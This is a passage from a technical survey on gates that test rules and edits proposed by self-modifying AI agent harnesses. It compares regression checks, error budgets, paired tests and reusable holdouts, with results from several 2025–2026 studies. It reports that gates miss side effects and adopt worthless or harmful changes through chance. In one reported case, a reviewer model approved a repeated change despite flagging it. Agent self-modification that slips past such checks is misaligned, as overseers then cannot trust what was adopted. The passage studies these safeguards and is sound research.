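The agents proposed 2,306 rules, of which 803 were decided by replay, with 420 kept and 383 rejected. Of the rejected rules, 211 (55%) had repaired the failure that prompted them but damaged something that used to work, and the other 172 had repaired nothing. A gate that checked only whether a rule repaired its original failure would have kept 631 rules, a third of which did damage elsewhere.

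That third could be too low. Two protected cases are a small sample, and the harness does not select them for relevance to the rule. If a rule breaks one protected case in ten, a random pair will include no broken case 81% of the time. The harness also stores only sessions in which something failed. Protected cases are therefore the parts of those sessions that went well, such as correct tool calls in a task that ended badly. Tasks that the agent has always handled perfectly never enter the collection.

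The count could also be too high. Five sessions scored on four metrics give 20 comparisons, and the gate rejects a rule after one bad result. If each comparison had an independent 3% chance of falling by 0.05 through luck alone, the gate would reject 46% of harmless rules. Tayebati and colleagues did not repeat their replays, so nobody knows how many of the 211 were false alarms. Errors by the models that score the sessions, which a later section covers, could add more false alarms. Some of the losses were large, including a fall of 0.60 in task completion. The count is good evidence that side effects are common, but not of how common they are.

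When the harness cannot replay a session, it uses a much weaker test. Replaying a Terminal-Bench session would have required rebuilding the whole environment, so the gate kept a rule if the failure became less frequent over the next three sessions. Where there was no earlier history, the gate treated the failure as having occurred every time before, so one clean session out of three was enough to keep the rule. If a failure occurs half the time, there is an 87.5% chance of at least one clean session in three even if the rule has no effect. The test also includes no protected cases. The gate rejected nothing in the four Terminal-Bench runs.

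The agents scored higher on task completion with the harness in all 16 pairs. The 95% confidence interval for the gain excluded zero in only two pairs, AppWorld with GPT-5.6 Terra (a gain of 0.022) and the shop tasks with Claude Sonnet 5 (0.032). Gains in all 16 pairs are more persuasive than those two alone, although the pairs share tasks and models and each ran from a single random seed.

However, these gains are evidence for the harness as a whole, and the gate is only one part of it. Isolating the gate's effect would require running the same harness with every proposed rule adopted immediately. Tayebati and colleagues designed this comparison but did not run it, and they say its outcome is open. The rejected rules might prove harmless in live use, or faster learning might outweigh the damage. The 211 rejected rules cannot replace this comparison, because an agent that had kept an early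 bad rule would have met different failures afterwards and written different rules.

### Four ways to count losses

Two other groups did run a version without a gate and got conflicting results. Comparing what their gates measure helps explain why.

*AgentDevel* (Zhang, 2026) treats each change to an agent as a software release. The system runs the candidate on the development tasks and counts how many go from fail to pass and how many go from pass to fail. On StableToolBench, a benchmark of tool use, the gate rejected the third candidate, which repaired 42 tasks and broke 28, but accepted the fifth, which repaired 18 and broke 4. Both had a net gain of 14, so a gate based on the total score could not have distinguished them.

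AgentDevel also checks whether the repaired tasks belong to the category of failure the change was meant to fix. This is a sensible test for luck, since random flips would scatter across categories. The share of repairs in the intended category was 41% for the third candidate and at least 74% for every accepted one. But the method sets no thresholds for any of these numbers, so anyone running it unattended would have to choose them. The gate also allows some losses. By my count of the published flips, the eight accepted releases repaired 142 tasks and broke 25.

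OpsHarness has two gates. The inner gate tests a change on the cases that prompted it. Accuracy must not fall, cost may rise by at most 5%, and at least one of the two must improve. The outer gate applies the same limits to a separate set of past cases but doesn't require an improvement. The system redraws this set before each round of changes, balancing it across fault types and time periods, which helps avoid the overuse of a held-out set seen in Self-Harness. The protection is weaker within a round, because a rejected proposal goes back for revision with the cases it failed, up to three times, and the revised version is then no longer tested on unseen cases. Both gates also use total accuracy, so a change that fixes five cases and breaks five others can pass the outer gate.

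The strictest rule is in *HarnessX* (2026), a system that evolves harnesses from records of past runs. Its gate rejects any candidate that fails a task an earlier version solved. A task counts as solved if either of two attempts succeeds. Random variation can make this gate reject harmless edits and miss real losses. Suppose the incumbent has solved 75 tasks and succeeds on each in 90% of attempts. A harmless edit, which leaves those rates unchanged, would pass each task 99% of the time with two attempts but pass all 75 only 47% of the time, so the gate would reject it more than half the time. An edit that cuts the success rate on one task from 90% to 60% would fail both attempts at that task only 16% of the time, so the gate would usually miss the loss.

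The table shows how these rules apply to the refund agent's second scenario, in which the edit repairs 18 of 100 tasks and breaks 14 of the 70 that worked. The table assumes that the edit repairs the original failure and that the test results are accurate.

| Gate | Loss it permits | Decision on 18 repaired, 14 broken |
|---|---|---|
| Original failure only | any | keeps it |
| OpsHarness | none in total accuracy | keeps it |
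| Self-Healing Harness | less than 0.05 on any metric, in up to two protected cases | keeps it 64% of the time, if the two cases are random |
| AgentDevel | a few broken tasks, with no fixed number | probably rejects it |
| HarnessX | no broken task | rejects it |

The disagreement over running without a gate is about how much these losses matter in the end. Huang and colleagues ran OpsHarness on a stream of incidents in 12 batches, with one round of changes per batch. The version without a gate kept any change that helped with the incidents that prompted it. Averaged over four models, its accuracy in the last batch was 0.33, compared with 0.43 for an agent that never changed and 0.83 for the full system. With DeepSeek-V4, the ungated version's accuracy rose to 0.4 and then fell to zero. These results are the best available evidence that checking changes only against the original failure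 can leave an agent worse off than not modifying itself at all.

In Zhang's experiment on WebArena, a benchmark of tasks on realistic websites, removing the gate raised the number of broken development tasks from 18 to 95. Yet the final score on held-out tasks was slightly higher without the gate, at 35.0% compared with 34.2%. The figures are hard to reconcile because both versions started from the same agent and the gated one repaired 196 more tasks than it broke, compared with 135 for the ungated one, but the gated version still scored lower on the development tasks, at 78.5% compared with 81.0%. Variation between runs might explain this. The 0.8-point difference on held-out tasks would be weak evidence in any case, but a gate that prevents losses may also block some gains.

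### How large the gain must be

Rejecting every change that causes a loss would block useful changes, but judging changes only by total performance would allow any exchange of old successes for new ones. *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses* (Cai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) derives an intermediate condition that limits how much performance can change on tasks that worked and specifies how much the failed tasks must gain to offset that change.

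For each task t, let a(t) be the candidate's expected score minus the incumbent's, with scores between 0 and 1. Let ψ(t) be the probability that the incumbent fails the task, and let Z be the average of ψ(t) over all the tasks that users bring, which is the incumbent's overall failure rate. Since ψ(t) and 1 − ψ(t) add up to one, the overall gain splits into two parts:

overall gain = average of ψ(t)·a(t) + average of (1 − ψ(t))·a(t).

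A task that the incumbent fails in 30% of runs counts as 0.3 of a failed task when measuring gains and 0.7 of a solved task when measuring losses. This avoids having to label an inconsistent task as either failed or solved.

Call the first part L. It is the gain from failed tasks, measured as a share of all tasks. The second part equals (1 − Z) times the average change on the *retained* tasks, meaning tasks weighted by how often the incumbent succeeds. Now let D be the average size of the change on retained tasks, ignoring whether each change is up or down. The average change cannot be lower than −D, which would mean that every change was a loss. Therefore

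overall gain ≥ L − (1 − Z)·D.

If the gate rejects every candidate with D above some limit δ, the candidates that remain are certain to be improvements whenever

L > (1 − Z)·δ.

If an incumbent fails 30% of its tasks and the gate allows an average change of 0.02 on retained tasks, losses on those tasks can lower the overall score by up to 0.7 × 0.02 = 0.014, or 1.4 percentage points. Gains on failed tasks must add more than that to the overall score to outweigh the largest allowed loss. Because failed tasks make up only 30% of the total, the success rate on them has to rise by more than 0.014 / 0.3, or about 4.7 percentage points.

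The gate has only estimates of these quantities. Suppose that the estimate of L could be off by ε_L, that of D by ε_D and that of Z by ε_Z. The rule that Cai and colleagues call Two-Gate sets a threshold τ for the estimated gain, and accepts a candidate if its estimated L is at least τ and its estimated D is at most δ. For the guarantee to hold, τ must satisfy

τ > ε_L + (1 − Z + ε_Z)·(δ + ε_D),

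where Z is now the estimated failure rate. Each error enters in the direction that hurts the candidate. With errors of 0.01 for the gain, 0.02 for the retained change and 0.03 for the failure rate, the threshold is

0.01 + (0.70 + 0.03) × (0.02 + 0.02) = 0.0392.

That is about 13 points on the failed tasks instead of 4.7. Nearly two-thirds of the required gain now covers uncertainty in the measurements, so better measurement would let the gate accept many smaller improvements. (How many runs it takes to get errors this small is a matter for the next section.)

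If the error limits hold with at least 95% probability, the gate has at most a 5% chance of adopting a candidate that is no better than the incumbent. The guaranteed gains also add up over successive adoptions, provided that the combined error probability of all steps stays within the overall allowance and the mix of user tasks stays the same. This rules out bio-creep in the overall score, because every adopted step has to improve it.

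A limit of δ on the average change across retained tasks does not protect small groups of users, because it permits a change of up to δ/w within a group that makes up a share w of those tasks. With δ at 0.02, a group with a 5% share could lose 40 percentage points, and one with a 2% share could lose everything. If customers with two recent orders make up 2% of the cases the refund agent handles well, an edit that refunds the wrong item for every one of them could pass. Cai and colleagues describe a stricter version that limits the average change in every group above a chosen size. For groups as small as 5%, it can need about 20 times as much data. When the operator already knows which groups matter, giving each one its own protected cases and limit takes less data.

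The choice of δ also determines whether the gate accepts some edits. In the scenario with 18 repairs and 14 losses, L is 0.18 and D is 14/70, or 0.20. A gate with δ at 0.02 rejects the edit. With δ at 0.20, the gain of 0.18 exceeds 0.7 × 0.20 = 0.14, and the edit passes. The overall score improves, as the theorem states, but it is up to the operator to decide whether that improvement justifies breaking 14 tasks.

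### The performance ceiling

Above a certain level of performance, no candidate can satisfy the Two-Gate rule. As an agent gets better, fewer failures remain to be repaired, so L can only be small. But the gate still requires enough gain to cover the full permitted change on retained tasks, even if the candidate changes none of them.

Let J be the incumbent's expected score over all user tasks. The gain from failed tasks cannot exceed 1 − J, the distance to a perfect score. Combining this with the requirement on L gives the ceiling

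J < 1 − (1 − Z)·δ − ε,

where ε combines the errors in estimating scores on single tasks, the change on retained tasks and the failure rate. (It is a different sum from the one in the example above.) If tasks are simply passed or failed, 1 − Z equals J, and the condition becomes J < (1 − ε)/(1 + δ). For δ = 0.02 and perfect measurement, the gate can confirm improvements only while the agent solves less than 98% of its tasks. With a combined error of 0.05, the ceiling falls to 93%. If the gate also raises δ to 0.20, it falls to 79%. A more tolerant gate therefore stops accepting improvements sooner, because it has to assume that each candidate uses up the whole tolerance in losses.

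The agent could still improve beyond the ceiling, but this gate could not confirm it. Cai and colleagues propose a second rule, Measured-margin, which subtracts the candidate's estimated losses on retained tasks instead of the full allowance. A candidate that breaks nothing then needs only a gain larger than the measurement error.

This rule also corrects a second weakness in Two-Gate, which limits improvements on retained tasks as well as losses because D ignores direction. If the current agent randomly fails each task 30% of the time and a candidate never fails, the retained tasks change by an average of 0.30, all of it improvement, yet a gate with δ at 0.02 rejects the candidate. Language models are normally inconsistent in this way, so Measured-margin looks like the better choice in most cases.

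Cai and colleagues prove a minimum for the expected number of test runs that any rule needs in the worst case. This minimum doubles each time the remaining distance to a perfect score halves, so the last few points take many more runs to confirm.

In their experiment, a cautious gate rejected all but two of 288 generated changes to a harness. They tested each change on 48 validation tasks from DS-1000, a set of data-science problems in Python. On separate tasks, 26% to 39% of the changes met the gate's target by their measured averages, depending on how the system had generated them. Further runs confirmed that one rejected change improved the overall score on those tasks by at least 5.5 points. The gate had estimated that change's gain from failed tasks at 0.146, well above the required 0.05, but the lower end of the confidence interval was 0.038.

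The experiment does not test the guarantee. Its target allowed an average change of 0.50 on retained tasks. With that allowance, a gain of 0.05 on failed tasks ensures an overall improvement only if the incumbent fails more than 90% of its tasks.

### Changes that pass singly and fail together

All the rules so far apply to one candidate change at a time. An agent that has adopted dozens of changes runs them together, and the combination can perform worse than any of the individual tests indicated.

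Tayebati and colleagues saw this on AppWorld with GPT-5.6 Luna. They divided the run into quarters and compared the agent's task-completion score with that of the same model without the harness. The agent scored 0.017 higher in the first quarter, 0.009 higher in the second and 0.006 higher in the third, but 0.016 lower in the fourth. Meanwhile, the average number of active rules grew from 13 to 70, and the amount of text the model read per turn grew from 1.5 to 2.5 times the baseline's. They suggest two possible causes, which their data cannot separate. The growing number of rules may compete for the model's attention, or individually sound rules may contradict each other.

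The gate had tested each rule together with those already active, so its tests covered combinations of rules. But the fall of 0.033 over 57 additional rules averages about 0.0006 per rule, which is less than one-eightieth of the gate's margin of 0.05 and too small for any replay of five sessions to detect.

One declining run does not show that more rules generally make an agent worse. The same analysis covered five runs, three of which trended upwards, and a trend as strong as the decline would appear by chance in about one in ten sets of five runs. With GPT-5.6 Terra, the agent went from 10 to 47 rules on AppWorld and stayed ahead of its baseline in every quarter.

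HarnessX reports a more abrupt drop on telephone-company support tasks from τ³-Bench. In each of five consecutive rounds, the system adopted a change that added a reminder to the agent's instructions. The success rate rose from 89.5% to 100%, then fell to 94.7% as later reminders conflicted with earlier ones. In the next round, the model that reviews proposals flagged that all five previous changes were of the same type, but it approved a sixth reminder because its predictions had been accurate and the gate had recorded no regressions. The success rate fell 14 points to 80.7%. Two rounds later, the system recovered by replacing the reminders with a structural change.

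A second run declined more slowly. On GAIA, a set of questions that require several steps of research, a single harness for GPT-5.4 peaked at 73.8% in the fourth round and ended at 49.5%, a loss of 25 tasks out of 103 under a rule that forbids losing any. *HarnessX* attributes both declines to the pass-or-fail scoring, which misses a task that becomes less reliable until it fails both attempts. This explains how damage can build up unnoticed, but it does not seem to fully explain the 14-point fall. The tasks behind that fall did fail, so rerunning all the solved tasks before adoption should have exposed most of it.

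An earlier warning sign in the telephone-company run was that the agent was already 5.3 points below its best version when the sixth reminder came up. A gate that also compared candidates with the best earlier version, as the previous section recommended, could have stopped there.

### Retesting the accumulated set

The Self-Healing Harness has a second check for this purpose. It replays every stored case with all the current rules active, and the rule set fails if any case drops by 0.05 or more on any metric, regardless of improvements elsewhere. This can catch a conflict between two rules if both apply to a stored case and the damage is large enough. It can also catch a loss that the admission test missed because that test replayed only two protected cases.

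Tayebati and colleagues explain why the check could not have prevented the decline on AppWorld. The stored cases came only from sessions with a confirmed error, but the decline appeared across all tasks. The loss on any single case was also too small to cross the margin. And if the cause was an overcrowded collection of rules, replaying an old session may not reproduce what the agent looks up and is distracted by in live work.

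The parallel run without any rules revealed the decline. An agent in ordinary use has no such run, but its operator could create one by occasionally switching off all the adopted rules for a sample of current tasks. If the rules no longer help on average, switching off half of them at a time would narrow down the cause. These tests require extra runs, and testing on live customers gives some of them an agent that may be worse, so a simulated environment is preferable where one exists.

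Another approach is to separate conflicting changes. When an edit helps some tasks and harms others, HarnessX can create a second version of the harness and send each type of task to whichever version has done better on it. The gate then tests an edit only on the tasks that its version handles. On GAIA with GPT-5.4, this approach reached 87.4% after 15 rounds with no decline from its peak, and used a quarter fewer tokens than the single harness. However, the system evolved and measured the versions on the same 103 questions, so the result is little evidence of whether it would send new questions to the right version.

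Some combinations of edits are dangerous even though each edit passes alone and no old task gets worse. Suppose the refund agent adopts an edit that lets customers without an order number verify their identity with the last four digits of their payment card. Later it adopts another that helps customers identify a purchase by reading out the order details, including those four digits. A stranger who knows only a customer's e-mail address can then ask for the digits and use them to claim the refund.

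Retesting the accumulated edits together on stored cases would miss this flaw. The impostor in the stored case does not know the digits and never asks for them, so the agent still refuses the refund and the test passes. The flaw appears only in a conversation that uses both edits, and nobody had a reason to write one before both existed. Testing every combination is impractical, since 70 rules form 2,415 pairs and 54,740 groups of three. A gate could instead record which data and permissions each edit touches, and require a new joint test whenever a candidate edit touches the same data or permissions as an adopted one.

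## How many test runs are enough, and what repeated testing does to the error rate

All the gates so far rely on measured scores, and an agent's score varies between runs even when the agent is unchanged. How much evidence a gate needs depends first on how large this variation is.

### The same agent and the same task, with different results

*On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) reports 60,000 attempts by coding agents at the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. The study covered twelve combinations of model, agent program and temperature (the setting that controls how randomly a model picks its next token), and ran each combination ten times on the full set of tasks. The best and worst of each combination's ten runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points.

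The variation persisted at temperature 0, where a model should always pick the most probable token. Rounding errors and the way a server groups requests can change which token is picked when two are almost equally probable. On one task, two runs at temperature 0 produced the same first 93 tokens and then diverged. In the first run, the agent searched for a piece of code, looked inside a single file and inserted its fix in the wrong place. In the second, it checked the source, looked through the whole directory and solved the task.

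An agent's total score can stay the same between runs even when many individual results change. In *ComponentBench* (2026), GPT-5 mini scored 52.5% on 278 tasks in each of two runs, but 17.3% of the tasks changed outcome. In *WatchPoint* (2026), 11.5% of 980 web-development tasks changed outcome between two runs at temperature 0. At that rate, rerunning the unedited refund agent on its 100 tasks would change eleven or twelve results. In *AgentLens* (2026), 16 of 32 test scenarios passed in some of five identical runs and failed in others.

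Three runs per version, a common choice, are often too few. In *Identical Runs, Different Results*, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026) had agents improve a program that predicts flight delays, and ran each of six agent-model pairings 52 times. The typical spread between identical runs was larger than the gap between the best and worst pairings. Comparisons based on three runs of each pairing favoured the weaker one 28% to 44% of the time. Telling the agents apart would take 39 to 113 runs of each, by the usual approximation.

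A pass rate varies less between runs when it is measured over many tasks. For a typical amount of variation between runs, Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that each version needs about 36 runs of the full benchmark to detect a gain of one percentage point, 9 runs for two points and 2 runs for five. These figures assume a 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting the gain. On a benchmark of 500 tasks, 9 runs are 4,500 attempts per version.

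Those figures apply only to differences on the same 500 tasks. Repeating a task does not make up for having too few tasks, and data in *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) make it possible to work out by how much. For the model Sonnet on 87 tasks, the variance of the scores was 0.143 between tasks and 0.040 between repeats of the same task. As an estimate of performance on tasks of this kind, the average of one run per task therefore has a standard error of

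√((0.143 + 0.040) / 87) = 0.046,

or 4.6 percentage points. Five runs per task reduce this only to 4.2 points. Five times as many tasks, with one run each, would reduce it to 2.1. A gate with a limited number of runs should usually spend them on new tasks, and give each task to both versions so that differences in difficulty partly cancel.

### Forty worthless candidates

Suppose that a gate handles all this correctly and has a 5% chance of adopting a candidate that is no better than the incumbent. For a single decision this is a conventional standard. Now suppose that the agent proposes 40 candidates in a row, that all of them are worthless, and that the gate tests each one independently. The chance that it adopts at least one is

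1 − 0.95⁴⁰ = 0.87,

and on average it adopts two. Forty is not many. The agents that Tayebati and colleagues studied proposed 2,306 rules.

This is the worst case, since some candidates will be real improvements and some tests are stricter than their nominal level. But the number of worthless candidates isn't known in advance, and an agent that writes edits easily can produce any number of them. Searching through more edits makes the problem worse. If the system tries 40 edits on some tasks and sends the highest scorer to the gate with the same results as evidence, it has run 40 tests and reported one. Selecting the best of even four runs can have a large effect. *When Agents Fail* (2026) reports a 19.4-point gap between the best and the average of four runs for one combination of model and harness.

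### The certificate and the error budget

*Statistical Gödel Machines* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025, revised 2026) keeps the structure of Schmidhuber's machine but replaces the proof with a statistical *certificate*. The system may use any method to search for candidates on development tasks, but it must freeze the candidate, the incumbent, the scoring rule and the test before confirmation. The gate then collects new evidence and, on attempt k, adopts the candidate only if it passes the test at significance level α_k. A valid certificate guarantees that a candidate no better than the incumbent passes with probability at most α_k, whatever happened before attempt k.

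The levels come out of an *error budget* δ, the total probability of false adoption allowed over the whole series. One suitable schedule is

α_k = δ / [k(k + 1)].

With δ = 0.05, the first attempt is allotted 0.025, the second 0.0083, the third 0.0042 and the tenth 0.00045. Since 1/[k(k + 1)] equals 1/k − 1/(k + 1), neighbouring terms cancel in the sum, and the first k attempts together use δ·k/(k + 1). This total approaches δ but never exceeds it.

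The proof of the guarantee is short. A false adoption at attempt k requires a worthless candidate and a passed test, which together have probability at most α_k. The probability that at least one of several events occurs is at most the sum of their probabilities (the *union bound*). Therefore

P(at least one false adoption) ≤ α₁ + α₂ + α₃ + … ≤ δ.

The attempts need not be independent, which matters here because each candidate builds on what the agent learned from earlier ones. If the measure of success also stays the same throughout, then with probability at least 1 − δ every adopted change actually improves the agent by that measure. Unlike Schmidhuber's proof, the certificate does not account for the edit's effect on later rewrites.

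Failed attempts must count because each one is another chance for a worthless candidate to pass by luck. If a gate moved to the next level only after an adoption, every worthless candidate would be tested at the first level, 0.025, until one passed. The probability of one passing within 40 attempts would be 1 − 0.975⁴⁰, or 64%, and eventually it would be almost certain. For the same reason, Wu and colleagues require the gate to reserve α_k in permanent storage before it sees any results. A crash or restart must not reset the counter. Five candidates in one round count as five attempts, unless a test designed for joint comparison covers them. Preliminary screening on development tasks does not count as an attempt, provided that confirmation uses none of the screening results.

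If the operator knows the number of attempts in advance, splitting the 0.05 equally is simpler. With 40 attempts, each gets 0.05/40 = 0.00125. This is stricter than the schedule above for the first five attempts and more lenient after that.

### A paired test, worked through

When tasks are simply passed or failed, only those on which the versions disagree tell the gate which one is better. If the versions are equally good, each disagreement is as likely to favour one as the other, like a coin toss. Suppose that both versions attempt the same 100 new tasks, that 18 are solved only by the candidate and 7 only by the incumbent. The relevant probability is that of 18 or more heads in 25 tosses:

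p = 726,206 / 2²⁵ = 0.022.

With δ = 0.05, the same evidence is enough for this candidate to pass as the first attempt, where the level is 0.025, but not as the second, where it is 0.0083. The level is stricter on the second attempt because the guarantee covers the whole series, and the first attempt was already one opportunity to pass by chance. To pass, the 25 disagreements would have to split at least 19 to 6 on the second attempt (p = 0.0073) and at least 22 to 3 on the tenth.

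The refund agent's rise from 70 to 74 solved tasks would fail this test even as the first attempt. If the edit repaired four tasks and broke none, p = 0.0625. If it repaired 18 and broke 14, p = 0.30. In the second case, 32 of the 100 tasks changed outcome. At that rate, the gate would need about 1,570 tasks to have an 80% chance of confirming a true four-point gain.

### Evidence that a gate may inspect at any time

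The paired test is valid when the number of tasks is chosen in advance. Adding 50 tasks because the result fell just short after 100, then testing again, gives the candidate another chance to pass by luck. A gate that kept adding tasks and repeating an ordinary test would eventually adopt almost any candidate exactly as good as the incumbent.

An *anytime-valid* test allows unlimited looks. It works like a bet against the claim that the candidate is no better. The gate starts with one unit of play money. After each task it multiplies the stake by 1 + λ if only the candidate succeeded, by 1 − λ if only the incumbent did, and by 1 if they agreed, where λ is a fraction chosen beforehand. After n tasks the stake is

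E_n = (1 + λX₁)(1 + λX₂) … (1 + λX_n),

where each X is +1, −1 or 0. If the candidate is no better, the expected stake never rises. A result called Ville's inequality then says that the chance of the stake *ever* reaching 1/α is at most α. The gate can therefore check after every task and adopt as soon as E_n ≥ 1/α_k.

This freedom means that a candidate needs more evidence to pass. With λ = 0.2, 18 wins and 7 losses give a stake of 1.2¹⁸ × 0.8⁷ = 5.6, but the first attempt requires 1/0.025 = 40. The best λ in hindsight, 0.44, would have given only 12.2, and choosing it in hindsight would invalidate the test. If the candidate kept winning 72% of the disagreements, the stake would reach 40 after about 54 disagreements in total. The choice of λ also matters a great deal for small gains. At λ = 0.2, the stake tends to shrink when the candidate wins 55% of disagreements or fewer, so such an improvement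 may never pass. A gate can average several stakes with different values of λ, but it must fix those values in advance.

The harness gate in SEA, the architecture whose control runs appeared earlier, uses evidence of this kind. It runs both versions at the same time on the same tasks with matching random seeds and computes a lower bound on the gain that remains valid at every look. It then subtracts a penalty that grows with the difference between the two versions' score distributions, because adopting an edit changes the work from which later evidence comes. The gate adopts the edit if

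lower bound − penalty ≥ −tolerance.

With a tolerance above zero, this is a non-inferiority test against the incumbent, so it allows bio-creep. Sengupta also treats the penalty's strength as a setting, because nobody can estimate it during operation and guarantee the estimate. Sengupta leaves open whether the whole combination is safe.

SEA uses a different schedule, which gives attempt k an error budget of δ/[3.39 k log²(k + 1)]. Compared with δ/[k(k + 1)], it gives more to the first attempt (0.61δ instead of 0.5δ), less to roughly the next fifty, and more to all later ones. Sengupta points out that replacing 3.39 with the obvious-looking 2 would bring the total to 1.69δ, an error that nobody would notice from the gate's behaviour.

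There is almost no evidence of how this gate performs in practice. A round with the gate took about 90 minutes, compared with about 7 for the rest of the system, so Sengupta switched it off in the full runs. The gate accepted nothing in the one run that used it.

### How many tasks a five-point gain needs

Wu and colleagues give a formula for a number of tasks that is always sufficient for a simple fixed-size test. Let μ be the true gain and β the acceptable chance of missing it. With fresh pairs, each a newly drawn task that both versions attempt, the test succeeds with probability at least 1 − β if

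n > (2/μ²) · (√log(1/α) + √log(1/β))².

For a five-point gain (μ = 0.05), 80% power (β = 0.2) and α = 0.05, the two square roots are 1.73 and 1.27. The square of their sum is 9.0, and 2/μ² is 800, so the test needs about 7,200 pairs. The tenth attempt, with α = 0.00045, needs about 13,100 pairs. Each pair takes two runs of the agent, so that attempt would take over 26,000 runs.

Few operators could run that many tests, but the bound is conservative because it allows for scores that vary as widely as possible. Two versions of an agent usually get the same result on most tasks, and the exact paired test uses this agreement to reduce the number of pairs needed. If the versions disagree on 25% of tasks, a normal approximation gives about 620 pairs at α = 0.05 and 1,730 at the tenth attempt. If they disagree on 10%, these figures fall to about 250 and 690. Anytime-valid tests can also stop early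 when a gain is large.

The number of pairs needed depends most on the size of the gain, μ. Doubling μ cuts that number to about a quarter. It is practical to confirm a change that solves ten more tasks in every hundred, but usually not one that solves only one more.

### What the budget achieves in simulation

Wu and colleagues tested the method in simulations where the true value of every change is known. In the first simulation, a program estimates the areas under 36 curves by dividing each curve into intervals, and success means an error within a set tolerance. Each trajectory has 40 rounds, and in each the system proposes a finer or coarser division. A quick screen on eight tasks decides whether the proposal goes to confirmation, which uses up to 1,024 pairs. The table shows results from 2,000 trajectories for each tolerance. "Fixed 5%" means an anytime-valid test at α = 0.05 for every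 attempt, and "budget" means 0.05/[k(k + 1)].

| Policy | Tolerance 0.001: trajectories with a false adoption | Final success rate | Pairs used | Tolerance 0.0001: trajectories with a false adoption | Final success rate | Pairs used |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Screen only | 76.5% | 75.82% | 320 | 0% | 60.96% | 320 |
| Fixed 5% | 0% | 77.68% | 2,634 | 0% | 60.96% | 859 |
| Budget | 0% | 77.66% | 2,848 | 0% | 60.96% | 1,021 |
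| Reject everything | 0% | 47.22% | 0 | 0% | 33.33% | 0 |

At the looser tolerance, screening alone led to at least one false adoption in three-quarters of the trajectories, and each of those included a harmful change. Yet the final success rate was only 1.8 points lower than with confirmation, presumably because later proposals could undo a bad step. Confirmation used about nine times as many pairs to gain those 1.8 points, and at the stricter tolerance it gained nothing. The budget did no better than the fixed 5% test at either tolerance. Rejecting every change avoided all false adoptions but gave by far the worst performance.

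The second simulation included proposals with no effect. These made up 30% of the total, while 25% brought a large gain, 20% a gain of 0.05 and 25% a loss of 0.10. Each attempt could use at most 512 observations. The table shows averages for two sizes of the large gain.

| Large gain | Policy | Trajectories with a false adoption | Improvements adopted | Final utility | Pairs used |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
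| 0.25 | Fixed 5% | 3.95% | 5.36 | 1.303 | 5,960 |
| 0.25 | Budget | 0.15% | 5.03 | 1.254 | 7,135 |
| 0.10 | Fixed 5% | 3.95% | 1.30 | 0.121 | 6,524 |
| 0.10 | Budget | 0.15% | 0.32 | 0.031 | 6,737 |

The budget nearly eliminated false adoptions, but when gains were small it also blocked three-quarters of the improvements. In two further settings, where success made later large gains more likely, the budget again lowered final utility, from 1.848 to 1.768 in the first and from 0.126 to 0.031 in the second. It also used more pairs than the fixed test, with 7,689 versus 5,969 in the first setting and 6,750 versus 6,554 in the second.

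The fixed test's error rate of about 4% is far below the 87% calculated for 40 worthless candidates. This is because the screen let through only about four candidates without effect per trajectory, and the anytime-valid test adopted roughly 1% of those instead of the permitted 5%. Another agent's rates could be higher. Almost all the false adoptions that the budget prevented were of changes that did nothing, and at most one trajectory in 2,000 included a harmful one. Whether the budget is worth its drawbacks therefore depends on what a false adoption does. An extra useless sentence in a prompt does little damage, but a useless edit to a refund rule may have side effects that the score doesn't measure.

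### Using the same test tasks again

A gate that requires hundreds or thousands of new tasks per attempt will soon run out of them; SWE-bench Verified, for example, has only 500. Most systems instead reuse a held-out set, as Self-Harness does, but an agent that keeps every change the gate accepts can eventually overfit to that set without ever seeing its tasks.

Statisticians have worked on this problem under the name *reusable holdout* since 2015, when Cynthia Dwork and colleagues proposed putting a program between the analyst and the held-out data to limit how much anyone learns about that data. The program compares each result on the development data with the held-out result. If they roughly agree, it returns the development result, which the analyst already knows. If they disagree, it returns the held-out result with random noise added, but only a limited number of times.

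A gate can apply the same idea by telling the agent only whether it accepted each candidate, with no scores or transcripts. Before attempt k, the agent has received k − 1 yes-or-no answers, so there are at most 2^(k−1) possible histories. Each history leads to one particular comparison if we treat the agent's random choices as fixed in advance. Dividing α_k by 2^(k−1) covers all of these comparisons. This makes the level 512 times stricter at the tenth attempt, but the number of tasks in the conservative formula grows only with the logarithm of that factor. One set of about 20,000 tasks would cover all ten attempts, whereas ten fresh sets would take about 113,000 tasks in total. If the gate returns exact scores, there are many more possible histories, and the saving shrinks or disappears.

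*Utility-Learning Tension in Self-Modifying Agents* (Wang, Dorchen and Jin, 2025) allows unlimited reuse of the validation set under a different condition. Its rule, also called Two-Gate but different from Cai and colleagues' rule, caps the variety of versions the agent may ever choose from. If the operator fixes this cap and the acceptance thresholds before anyone sees the validation set, a single error bound covers every permitted version, no matter how many edits the agent makes.

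This approach suits an agent that adjusts a few settings. With 1,000 possible configurations, there are about a million ordered pairs of incumbent and candidate, and the conservative formula requires about 23,000 tasks, however many changes the agent attempts. The approach does not suit free text, because a passage of 100 tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000 can take 10⁵⁰⁰ forms, and covering them all in the same way would require well over a million tasks.

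A third method is to draw tasks at random from a large fixed pool, with a new draw for each attempt. Wu and colleagues prove that their test then remains valid even if some tasks repeat, and they tried it on an image classifier with a pool of 49,968 images. The first candidate had gained 11.7 points on development images. In 25,000 random draws, it alone was right 3,941 times and the incumbent alone was right 954 times, so the gate adopted it. The second candidate had gained 0.43 points on development images, but this small gain disappeared in new draws, where it alone was right 401 times and the incumbent alone 405 times, and the gate rejected it.

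The guarantee covers only the pool. Later candidates can improve on these images without improving on others, and the test result will still be correct for the pool. The method also relies on tests that take little computation. Each confirmation took about half a minute of computation for 25,000 images, and an agent can spend longer than that on one task. For an agent in regular use, the best source of fresh tasks is often its own recent work, if the verifier can score it. Cai and colleagues likewise require new reference data after each adoption, because the agent used for comparison has changed.

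### Whether a strict budget ends in rejecting everything

The main objection to a lifetime error budget is that it deprives the agent of improvements. Each attempt is tested at a stricter level than the one before, so a gate with a fixed number of test runs becomes less likely to accept a real gain with each attempt. Feng and colleagues had already described this loss of power for medical software. Wu and colleagues calculated it for their second simulation, for a candidate with a true gain of 0.10 and at most 512 observations. The last column gives the highest power that any valid test could have at that level.

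| Attempt | Level α | Power of their test | Highest possible power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed 5%, any attempt | 0.05 | 28.7% | 73.3% |
| 1 | 0.025 | 23.6% | 62.0% |
| 2 | 0.0083 | 15.1% | 44.8% |
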